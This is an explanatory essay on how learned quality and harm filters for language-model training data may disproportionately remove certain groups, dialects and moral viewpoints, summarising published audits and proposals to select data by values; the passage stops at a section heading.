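# What learned filters leave out when they select training data about values

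## How learned filters choose training data

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages, and it learns grammar, facts and the things people commonly say about right and wrong. They then fine-tune it on a far smaller collection, typically questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to users instead of continuing their text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for this later phase: instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning on judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

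Much of what web crawlers collect is spam, boilerplate or duplication, and there is far too much for people to read, so developers use software to choose what to train on. Some of this software applies plain rules, such as a minimum length. The rest consists of learned filters, which are trained models whose scores determine which documents or answers stay in the training set. Quality filters are meant to keep well-written, informative or useful text. Harm filters, which may be word lists or classifiers, are meant to remove toxic, explicit or dangerous text. Neither kind is explicitly meant to select for moral outlook, but some moral outlooks may still be lost with the rejected text. A few researchers now propose selecting text for its values on purpose.

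### Scores, thresholds and weights

A filter gives each document $d$ a score $s(d)$. The developer picks a threshold $t$ and drops every document with $s(d) < t$. A group's retention rate is the share of its documents that are kept. Instead of dropping documents, a developer can change their weights by repeating those with high scores and sampling those with low scores less often. Researchers use the term data pruning when the aim is simply to shrink a dataset using such scores.

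*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the full selection process. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rules on length, symbols, repetition and spam, together with a language detector, cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, another gave each document a quality score, and the developers divided every topic into 20 tiers by score. They dropped the bottom 40% and repeated the best text up to seven times. Because the tiers are relative to a topic, a page about politics is ranked against other pages about politics, not against chemistry lessons. This protects topics, but it doesn't protect a viewpoint within a topic if people who hold that viewpoint tend to write in a lower-scoring style.

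A year later the practice looks much the same, with models doing more of the filtering. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model with openly available weights. Its English web pool started at 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut the pool to 47.0 trillion, and rule-based filters cut it to 14.9 trillion. A learned quality classifier then removed 55% of the remaining tokens, leaving 6.7 trillion.

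Even the rules owed something to a model. Reflection AI had a language model score a random sample of pages from 0 to 4 and then searched for rules with the highest efficiency,

$$e(F)=\frac{\bar q(D_{\text{keep}})-\bar q(D)}{r(F)},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average score of a set of pages and $r(F)$ is the share of tokens that rule $F$ removes. A rule that discards pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Staff inspected what each candidate would remove before adopting it, but the yardstick was the scoring model's number. Any slant in that number could therefore pass into rules that look neutral, such as a cut-off on word length.

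### Filters built on a reference corpus

One way to build a quality filter is to start from examples. The developer picks a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, labels it good, takes a sample of ordinary web text as the contrast, and fits a classifier to tell the two apart. A common choice is fastText, a fast linear classifier over words and short phrases. Its score for a document is

$$P(\text{reference}\mid d)=\sigma(w\cdot x_d+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

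where $x_d$ averages learned vectors for the document's words, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted weights. This is a probability of resemblance. A page scores low for sounding unlike the reference corpus, whether or not anyone would call it badly written.

The choice of corpus therefore matters a good deal, and it has moved away from encyclopedias. The classifier in *Olmo 3* has four sources of good examples:

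- OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat-200k, collections of instructions and dialogues that language models largely wrote;
- WildChat-1M, conversations between real users and a chatbot;
- ELI5, questions and answers from a Reddit forum that explains things simply.

"Good" here means something close to a helpful explanation in reply to a question, often in the style of a chatbot. Sermons and polemics are written very differently, whatever their merits.

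Classifiers of this type are also spreading to other languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested them by training one-billion-parameter models on the text they kept. When the classifiers kept only 10% of the text, so little Arabic remained that the experimenters had to repeat it ten times.

A perplexity filter uses the reference corpus differently. The developer trains a small language model on the corpus and measures how badly that model predicts each new document:

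$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If a language model gives every word in a document a probability of one in fifty, the document's perplexity is 50. Low perplexity means that the document resembles the model's training text, and the developer keeps documents whose perplexity is below some ceiling. CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers released in 2019, did this with models trained on Wikipedia. Classifiers now do much of the filtering, and the web pipeline in *Olmo 3* has no perplexity step.

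### Filters that copy a language model's ratings

Since 2024 many developers have replaced the reference corpus with an instruction. They ask a large language model to rate a sample of pages, then train a small, cheap model to reproduce the ratings on everything else. The best-known public recipe comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), in which a team at the company Hugging Face built a dataset called FineWeb-Edu:

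1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, rated 460,000 random web pages for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. The team fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of those ratings. Its input was an embedding of each page, a list of numbers that an existing model computes to represent the text.
3. They ran the small model over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and rounded its output to whole numbers.
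4. They kept every page with a score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9% of the total.

The instruction defines the score as a cumulative total of points. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the instruction, adding only a note on language, and reproduces its wording. The third point, which gets a page over the threshold, goes to text that is "appropriate for educational use and introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". A page can be wise, moving or true and still miss the threshold with two points. The FineWeb team aimed the prompt at primary and middle school so that the model would not favour highly technical pages.

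At the threshold of 3, the small model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 82%. The team treated Llama's ratings as the truth, so this score measures agreement with Llama. Human raters may judge pages differently. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), they scored a deliberately difficult set of pages 0.77 points lower than the language model did.

The recipe became popular because it raised benchmark scores. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same model trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 33% and 46%. The team also used benchmark scores to choose the threshold, picking the best compromise between knowledge tests and tests of everyday reasoning.

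Model developers currently use this method. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones, whose developers had a Mistral model rate text from 0 to 5 and trained a regression on the ratings. Reflection AI wrote its own instruction for a yes-or-no quality judgement, applied it to several hundred thousand documents and trained a small classifier on the labels.

Reflection AI also checked how well two older public filters matched its idea of quality. Using a small set of hand-picked pages with clear labels, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, it measured how often each filter ranked a good page above a bad one. Chance would give 50%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 52%, and the classifier from DCLM, an open data-curation project whose examples *Olmo 3* borrowed, scored 65%. Reflection AI's own classifier scored 91%, which is unsurprising because the company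 picked the test pages itself. The other two scores are more informative because they suggest that filters meant to measure quality can disagree almost completely about particular pages. Wu's (2026) survey of the field, *Data Optimization for LLMs*, also finds no agreed definition of data quality.

Filtering may also matter less as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared the DCLM dataset and more loosely filtered versions with the raw pool they came from. With a large enough model and enough training steps, the raw pool gave the lowest loss, meaning the best predictions. Developers have continued to filter despite this result, as in the Beam report, which appeared six months later.

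### Reward models

A reward model gives an answer a single number for how good it is, and it learns to do so from comparisons. Annotators, or another model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The standard version, as Lambert explains, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

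$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Developers usually start from a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and adjust the whole to minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

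averaged over the comparisons.

Reward models mostly supply the training signal for reinforcement learning, but they also work as filters. In rejection sampling, the developer has a model write several answers to each prompt, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on them. Lambert's November 2026 edition gives the method its own chapter among the core stages of training. Choosing web documents for pretraining with a preference-trained reward model would be a separate use, and neither *Olmo 3* nor Reflection AI describes it.

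Selecting answers by score can remove disagreement on contested questions from the training data. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to a moral dilemma and 40% prefer answer B. Under the formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$, from which the 60/40 split can be recovered. But a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep A every time, and the fine-tuning data will not reflect the preference of the other 40%.

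The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding the same constant to both answers' scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine whether a 2 on a question about tax means the same as a 2 on a question about abortion. The scores can be used to rank answers to one prompt, but applying a single threshold across unrelated documents requires them to be comparable between prompts, which the training doesn't ensure.

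### How a small bias grows

In this example, two groups of writers, A and B, produce equally good texts. The filter's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each group, but B's average is half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because B's style is further from the reference corpus. A threshold that keeps a share $p$ of group A is $z_p$ standard deviations above A's average, so group B's retention rate is $1-\Phi(z_p+0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column assumes that the groups were the same size before filtering.

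| Group A kept | Group B kept | A's rate divided by B's | B's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 | 19% |

The filter is equally biased in the top and bottom rows, and only the threshold differs. A bell curve thins out faster further from its centre, so the same half-step puts group B at a greater disadvantage at the extremes.

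Real filters cover much of this range. Reflection AI's classifier keeps 45% of the English text that reaches it, close to the top row. FineWeb-Edu is near the middle row, but its threshold is adjustable. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering it from 3 to 2 retains 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36%. Rejection sampling that keeps the best of a hundred answers is at the bottom. Repeating the highest-scoring text, as *Olmo 3* does, shifts the training data in the same direction as a tighter threshold.

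These figures depend on the shape of the curve. If the tails thin out more slowly, the ratio between the groups can level off instead of climbing. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers* plotted scores that bunch near zero with a long flat tail rather than forming a bell curve. Finding out how much a given filter magnifies a given bias therefore requires measuring retention at the threshold in use.

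### Value-laden text and silent exclusion

Value-laden data is text that expresses, argues for or illustrates judgements about what is right, good or important. Examples include a newspaper editorial on assisted dying, a fable, and a forum reply telling a woman to put her career before her parents' wishes. Such text is not labelled in a web crawl, so quality filters score it along with recipes and product reviews.

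Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers build their own values into a model when they define what a quality filter should keep, and that annotators' judgements shape what a model learns to value. They add that project managers and clients often set the priorities annotators apply. Wu observes that web data overrepresents majority perspectives, so the pool is uneven even before filtering.

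An exclusion is silent when nobody records or reports it and the usual tests of the trained model do not reveal it. Standard rules designed for ordinary prose nearly caused such an exclusion at Reflection AI. They would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each of the company's curated collections of mathematics, code and science pages. The company noticed because it wanted a model that was good at those subjects and so checked. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that its classifier favours pages on education and history over business, entertainment and travel, so that shift is not silent.

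These pipelines have had no such check for moral outlook. Reflection AI's table breaks removals down by subject, and *Olmo 3* divides its pool by topic and quality. The 43 tasks the Olmo developers used to steer their base model cover mathematics, code, science, reading and general knowledge. A model could lose most of its exposure to, say, Confucian arguments about family duty and still score well on nearly all of those tasks. The reports give no evidence on whether such a loss has occurred.

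### Proposals to select for values

The methods described so far are established practice, and their stated aim is quality or helpfulness. Two proposals would instead select data based on values.

The older proposal dates from 2024 and starts from synthetic data. Language models can now write enough text for pretraining, so a developer could generate large datasets that show the values it considers correct in a wide variety of circumstances. It would then test whether the model applies those values in new situations and refine the data accordingly. It would leave out all examples of unwanted behaviour, on the reasoning that an attacker could not draw rival values out of a model that had never been trained on them. The developer would also need a way to decide which of many millions of generated texts show the right values, and at that scale a learned filter is the obvious candidate.

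Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, make the selection step explicit. They work with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each document would receive a position $v(d)$ in this ten-dimensional space. The developer would choose a target $v^*$, keep the documents with

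$$\lVert v(d)-v^*\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

sample less from texts that reinforce the unwanted orientation, and continue pretraining on the result. The authors reserve this for cases in which prompting, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning have all failed to move a value far enough. Of the 20 combinations of model and value they examined, one qualified: tradition, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

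The paper reports no trained model produced by this procedure. Its validation table shows a perfect match for the last-resort category, but that result rests on a single case, and values are put in that category by default when methods that need fewer resources fall short. The match confirms that those methods failed again on new data, but it is no evidence that the filter would succeed.

The scoring is also less settled than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues' mapping converts answers on a survey scale into scores for the ten values, so scoring a free-form document would require another model to interpret the text. Even for the survey, the match between questions and values rests on a majority vote among five language models.

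A developer who wants more respect for tradition would set a target and draw a radius around it, but the radius applies to all ten values at once. An essay that honours tradition but also delights in pleasure could fall outside it. The filter would then reduce variety in the other nine values to shift one. The models it would act on already have little variety. Of the 21 that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, 11 show a smaller spread of values than any national population in the World Values Survey.

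## Whose writing quality filters remove

A developer who selects data for its values has to state a target, which other people can then criticise. Quality filters come with no such statement, so researchers find out what they favour by running them on texts of known origin and comparing scores or retention rates between groups. Four audits from 2022 to 2025 did this on a large scale, grouping texts by topic, occupation, place, dialect or the people mentioned. None grouped texts by moral outlook, so their evidence about values is indirect.

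### Two early audits of text filters

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from OpenAI's description. The filter is a linear classifier that uses single words and word pairs. The reference corpus combined Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, an open copy of a dataset OpenAI assembled from pages popular on Reddit. The rebuilt classifier distinguished this material from ordinary web text with 92% accuracy.

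The team then scored 910,000 articles published from 2010 to 2019 in the online student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The articles are all of roughly the same genre, but their writers' circumstances vary. The team used each school's address to match it to census data, school statistics and county election results. The schools aren't a random sample, because all of them used the same website template. A low score also didn't guarantee removal from GPT-3's data, because OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of applying a fixed threshold.

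Two years later, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on the open web in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, extracted the creator's interests, occupation and country from that page, and scored a different page from the same site with ten filters. Six were quality filters: four classifiers with different reference corpora, a perplexity filter, and the length, repetition and symbol rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. The other four were language identifiers, which developers use to keep only English pages.

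Developers set their thresholds differently, so the team tried two thresholds for most of the filters that produce a score. One keeps only the top tenth of pages, and the other drops only the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic, it would keep about 10% of the pages on every topic at the first threshold and drop about 10% at the second.

### Topic and style

Topic had large effects in both audits. In a regression on 10,000 school opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Sport raised the score by 25 points and music by 11, while Christmas lowered it by 6. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using the first or second person subtracted 5. At the extremes, an interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, and a report on Nike's advertising campaign with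 the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

The pronoun effect matters for data about values because people often use "you" when giving moral advice and "I" when giving moral testimony. But the effect is modest, and the measurement comes only from student opinion pieces.

On the open web, the pages that filters kept and removed depended on the reference corpus. For each quality filter that produces a score, the table shows the topic and self-described role kept most often and those removed most often. The "kept" columns give the share of pages in that topic or role that remain when the filter keeps 10% overall, and the "dropped" columns give the share removed when it drops 10% overall.

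| Reference corpus | Topic most kept | Topic most dropped | Role most kept | Role most dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix | news and media, 27% | homes, 21% | correspondent, 38% | home inspector, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | news and media, 32% | real estate, 20% | game developer, 43% | home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | news and media, 28% | blogs, 21% | correspondent, 32% | quilter, 25% |
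| Wikipedia (classifier) | research and universities, 26% | cleaning and repair, 22% | laureate, 35% | wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia (perplexity) | law, 24% | women's fashion, 24% | law clerk, 30% | jewellery designer, 17% |

Reddit users and Wikipedia editors link to a lot of news, and Wikipedia itself covers science and entertainment thoroughly, so these filters select largely for subject matter. The filtering method also matters. The classifier and the perplexity filter in the last two rows both learned from Wikipedia, but their topic rankings differed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to a language identifier's (0.86).

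A model probably loses little moral argument when filters remove the pages of estate agents and home inspectors. It probably loses more when they remove blogs, where people write about how they live and what they believe. The Reddit-based filter placed 18% of blog pages in its top tenth and 16% in its bottom tenth. The Wikipedia classifier dropped 19 to 20% of the pages of people who called themselves "momma", "mama" or "mommy", about twice the average rate.

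Newer filters still score some subjects higher than others. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and science scored among the highest. It also compared 100,000 pages with versions rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. Rephrasing raised the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages of two classifiers in Nvidia's NeMo Curator toolkit from about 1.2 to 1.6. Rephrasing changes a page's style but not its subject, so this test isolates the effect of style, which the audits could only infer from correlations.

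*Olmo 3* ranks pages for quality within each topic, which limits the filter's preference for some subjects over others. The topics come from *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts pages by 24 topics and 24 formats. A page's format reflects its style, intent and venue. The Olmo developers used the topics but not the formats, so a first-person essay about an election is still ranked against news reports and explainers about politics.

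### Comparison with other standards of quality

Gururangan and colleagues checked the rebuilt GPT-3 filter against three human standards of quality and found little agreement. If the filter's scores had tracked quality in some broader sense, losing the text it removes might matter little.

The researchers scored the quality of 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record of factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two score distributions did not differ significantly. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.

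They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a widely used test of English for foreign learners. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the essay answered. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on a moral question, whether young people give enough time to helping their communities, averaged 0.16. The likely reason is vocabulary, since the classifier uses only words and word pairs. Candidates who agree with a statement use many of the same words as those who disagree, so this gap is probably better evidence of which moral subjects get through than of which side does.

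The third standard was literary acclaim. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, non-fiction and long fiction scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than even amateur fan fiction. Such a filter would disadvantage a culture that hands down its ethics in verse or drama, whatever those ethics were.

### Class, occupation and country

The title of the 2022 audit asks whose language counts, and its best-known answer is the language of richer, better-educated and more urban places. Across 968 schools, an article's expected score rose by one percentage point with any of these differences:

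- a county population 14 points more urban;
- a local share of college graduates 17 points higher;
- local homes worth twice as much;
- a school four times as large.

These effects are small individually, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a wholly rural county and another is in a wholly urban one. The urban school has four times as many students, and its area has a graduate share 45 percentage points higher and homes worth four times as much. The fitted coefficients put the urban school's average score about 13 points higher. Still, the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools' newspaper scores. With the other factors held constant, public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on privilege.

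Lucy and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern for occupations. Pages by people in more prestigious jobs tended to score higher on all five of the quality filters in the table, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Pay was significantly related to scores only for the perplexity filter and the Gopher rules.

The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. With GPT-3's reference mix and a threshold that keeps a tenth of all pages, the filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages, which raised individuals' share of the data from 25% to 37%. The Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. The gap is partly because companies produce much of the content in low-scoring topics, such as online shops. But it mostly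 persisted within topics, where organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The finding is mildly reassuring for moral diversity, because personal writing as a whole is not what these filters remove most.

Geography mattered most for the language identifiers. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe, even though every page in the study had already passed a basic test for English. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and on others the software mistook product and place names for foreign text. Subject matter also contributed, as 29% of eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring cluster about industrial equipment.

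The pattern was weaker for the quality classifiers and sometimes reversed. Sites from the core English-speaking countries scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than others on the filter with GPT-3's mix, with topic, continent and length held constant.

The filters' average scores for countries showed no reliable link to gross domestic product. Three filters showed a weak correlation, but all three correlations depended on China, which has a huge economy and low-scoring pages, and none was significant without it. Total gross domestic product reflects the size of an economy more than the income of its people, so a test with income per head could come out differently. The null result therefore does not contradict the finding about richer neighbourhoods in the United States.

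### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar, which includes "he be driving" for a habitual action and can omit "is", as in "he at home". The team used a classifier, trained on Twitter posts, that estimates how likely a text is to be in this variety.

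The classifier flagged 0.18% of documents in a sample of RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus. In a sample of FineWeb it flagged about 0.03%, and in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed the classifier for educational quality, it flagged 0.0009%. When one corpus is a subset of another, the change in a group's share gives its relative retention rate:

$$\frac{r_{\text{flagged}}}{r_{\text{all}}}=\frac{\text{share after}}{\text{share before}}\approx\frac{0.0009\%}{0.03\%}\approx\frac{1}{33}.$$

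The educational filter thus kept flagged documents at roughly a thirtieth of the general rate. FineWeb-Edu retains about 9% of documents overall. At that rate, the groups' average scores in the previous section's bell-curve example would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations to produce a disparity that large.

However, that figure describes flagged documents, and the flag is unreliable. Three annotators, all native speakers with training in linguistics or a related field, read 1,054 texts, mostly ones that the classifier had flagged in C4, an older web corpus. They found recognisable features of African American Language in fewer than half. They confirmed a smaller share as the classifier's confidence rose, from 45% where it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 to 23% where it gave 0.9 or more. Weighting each band by its size gives about 42% overall. Many of the rest were lists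 of search terms or musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne, that share vocabulary with the dialect, and a filter for educational value would drop a page of search terms in any dialect.

The same problem affects the audit's best-known result. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, half of them flagged as African American Language and half as mainstream English. The filters included language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the DCLM classifier. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language texts lower average scores. But the team used only texts that the dialect classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8, and in that range annotators had confirmed 31% or fewer of the texts from C4. The texts flagged as African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, and both earlier audits had found that short texts score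 lower on most filters. The result also compares only average scores, so it doesn't show what share of the texts would pass any developer's threshold.

Deas and colleagues ran a second test on material of known origin: transcripts of conversations with African American speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than the lyrics and tweets, and 12 scored the tweets higher than the lyrics, so genre clearly affects the scores. But the test had no matching transcripts, lyrics and tweets in mainstream English, so it can't measure a penalty for the dialect itself. Together, the results make such a penalty likely for many filters but leave its size unknown.

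Two of the three filters that went against the trend used Wikipedia as their reference corpus. Deas and colleagues don't explain this. The reason may be that lists of musicians' names look more like an encyclopedia than like ordinary web text.

Keeping more flagged text would not necessarily add more of the community's own views. Annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing.

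### Captioned images

Developers of image models also filter their data, with similar disparities. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited a filter from DataComp, a public benchmark for selecting pairs of images and captions. The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and texts into vectors in one shared space. For an image with vector $u$ and a caption with vector $v$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

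$$s=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Developers take a high score to mean that the caption describes the picture. Hong and colleagues used DataComp's threshold of 0.243, which kept the top 30% of the pairs, or 3.84 million of 12.8 million.

CLIP learned from English captions, and the filter kept 48% of these, the highest rate for any language. It generally kept a larger share of pages from Western countries than from others, though there were exceptions. When the team located websites by their internet addresses, India had the highest rate among the larger countries, at 43%, and Japan had the lowest, at 10%.

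The team uses the term "exclusion amplification" for a pattern in which a group that starts small and has a below-average retention rate becomes an even smaller share of the data. A group's share after filtering is its old share multiplied by its retention rate and divided by the overall rate. In a sample of 11,000 pictures with a single face, those that commercial software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after it. The pattern did not hold for every minority. When the team sorted the same faces by their similarity to a reference set of photographs, the Black group had the highest retention rate, followed by the Latino, white and Asian groups.

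Software guessed these labels, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that a person's identity caused a picture's removal. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions. Captions also seldom argue for anything, so this audit is the least closely related of the four to moral outlook. It is relevant because the filter was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not designed for selecting data.

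*FineVision* (2025), a report on an open collection of image-text data, cites 2024 research on models trained only on English pairs. These models understood other cultures less well and served poorer groups worse, but they scored higher on Western-centred benchmarks. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have thought the filter improved the model.

### From groups to moral views

All four audits found that filters treated groups unequally, but none trained a model on the data the filters kept, so they cannot show what a model would fail to learn. The text audits from 2022 and 2024 also tested filters that are now at least three years old, although Ziems and colleagues still cited both in May 2026 as evidence that quality filters exclude communities and topics. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues have since audited filters by gender and regional origin in *Epistemic Injustice in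 Language Models* (2026), but their results mainly concern harm filters.

A few measurements relate more closely to moral or political outlook. Gururangan and colleagues added each county's 2016 Republican vote share to their regression on schools. A vote share 10 points higher was associated with an average score 1.1 points lower, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer significant. The reference corpus might explain such a bias, since Reddit users in 2016 were more than twice as likely to identify as liberal as conservative. But Republican counties also tend to be rural, and the researchers thought wealth and geography were more likely to influence students' writing than their parents' politics, so they left vote share out of the main analysis. They did not check whether a conservative article scored lower than a liberal one from the same school.

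The filters show no consistent bias for or against religion. In the study by Lucy and colleagues, "atheist" was among the ten self-described roles whose pages were kept most often by both the GPT-3 mix and the Reddit-based filter, at 32% and 31% when the filters kept a tenth of all pages. This may be because both reference corpora include pages linked from Reddit. No religious role was among the ten most kept or ten most dropped by either of these filters. The fastText language identifier instead kept pages by people in the roles "christian", "catholic" and "missionary" most often, at 31 to 32%, and kept 28% of those by atheists. The perplexity filter kept 19% of pages from sites about God and church, nearly twice the average.

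In the image data, by contrast, "Christian" was one of the identity words with the lowest retention rates, along with "gay", "lesbian", "transgender" and "Latinx". A developer could therefore unintentionally tilt a dataset towards or away from believers by choosing a different filter. These figures describe labels rather than the content of the pages, so the page that Lucy and colleagues scored for an atheist's website might have been about an unrelated subject such as cycling.

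Suppose that a filter acts only on group membership, and that within each group $g$ it is as likely to keep a text that expresses a moral view $V$ as one that doesn't. The view's share after filtering is then

$$P(V\mid\text{kept})=\frac{\sum_g P(g)\,r_g\,P(V\mid g)}{\sum_g P(g)\,r_g},$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the pool and $r_g$ its retention rate. Take two groups of equal size with retention rates of 10% and 3.7%. If 40% of texts from the favoured group express the view and 60% from the other, filtering moves the view's overall share only from 50% to 45%. If the view appears in 90% of the disfavoured group's texts and nowhere else, its share falls from 45% to 24%. A large bias against a dialect or region can thus do little to views that many groups hold while almost halving the presence of a view that belongs to one community.

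The evidence suggests that values are only loosely connected to group membership. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model wrote short descriptions of people's values based on judgements they had already made. In four of the five datasets that recorded demographics, these descriptions predicted the same people's other judgements better than the demographics did. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of questions from US opinion polls, so group membership may be a better guide to political opinions than to other judgements. Combining the descriptions with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

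*ExpertIVS* (2026) ran a test in the opposite direction, giving language-model agents written accounts of survey respondents' values and asking them to reconstruct the respondents' demographic details. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenya to 59.2% for the United Kingdom. Country was the easiest detail to recover, which suggests that region is a better proxy for values than most other demographic details, though the agents' own limits may explain some of their mistakes.

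The assumption behind the formula may also be false, because a filter can treat views differently within a group. For example, a filter might keep 10% of the texts from every region and dialect, but mostly keep detached, explanatory prose and drop exhortation. It would then remove much of the writing from moral traditions that rely on preaching, and an audit by region or dialect would find no disparity. To detect the loss, researchers would have to score texts that defend different moral positions but match in topic, dialect and length, and then compare which ones pass the developer's actual threshold.

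## What harm filters remove, and whether filtering shifts political views

Harm filters have a narrower aim than quality filters, and the simplest is a list of words that anyone can read. Google researchers used such a list in 2020 to build C4, the web text on which they trained a model called T5. They dropped every page containing a listed word, whatever the context. The list, usually called the Shutterstock list, was first used to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive words as people typed. C4 is old for this field, but versions exist with and without the word filter, so researchers could study exactly what it removed.

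### The C4 word list

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 100,000 of the removed pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, but others covered medicine, science, law, politics, infant care and religion.

The team then searched for 22 patterns of words that name a group, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white". For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal, which amounts to

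$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{page mentions the group})}{P(\text{removed})}.$$

A value of zero means that the list removes pages mentioning the group at the average rate, and a positive value means that it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientations had the highest values. The researchers read a random sample of 50 of these removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages were therefore ones the list was meant to remove, but the rest included legislative debates on same-sex marriage.

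Those debates are plainly data about values. Because the list includes the word "sex", it can remove a sermon against sex before marriage as well as an essay rejecting the sermon. A filter like this probably removes text from both sides of a moral argument, although Dodge and colleagues did not count how much came from each side. The list also affected T5's vocabulary. The developers derived the model's word pieces from the cleaned text, in which "sex" never occurs, so the model has to read the word as "s" followed by "ex".

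Dialect made a large difference too. The list removed 42% of the pages that a statistical model assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for white-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, and Dodge and colleagues did not report how many of the removed pages in each dialect were pornographic, so the gap doesn't measure how much ordinary writing each community lost.

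### Mentioning a group and abusing it

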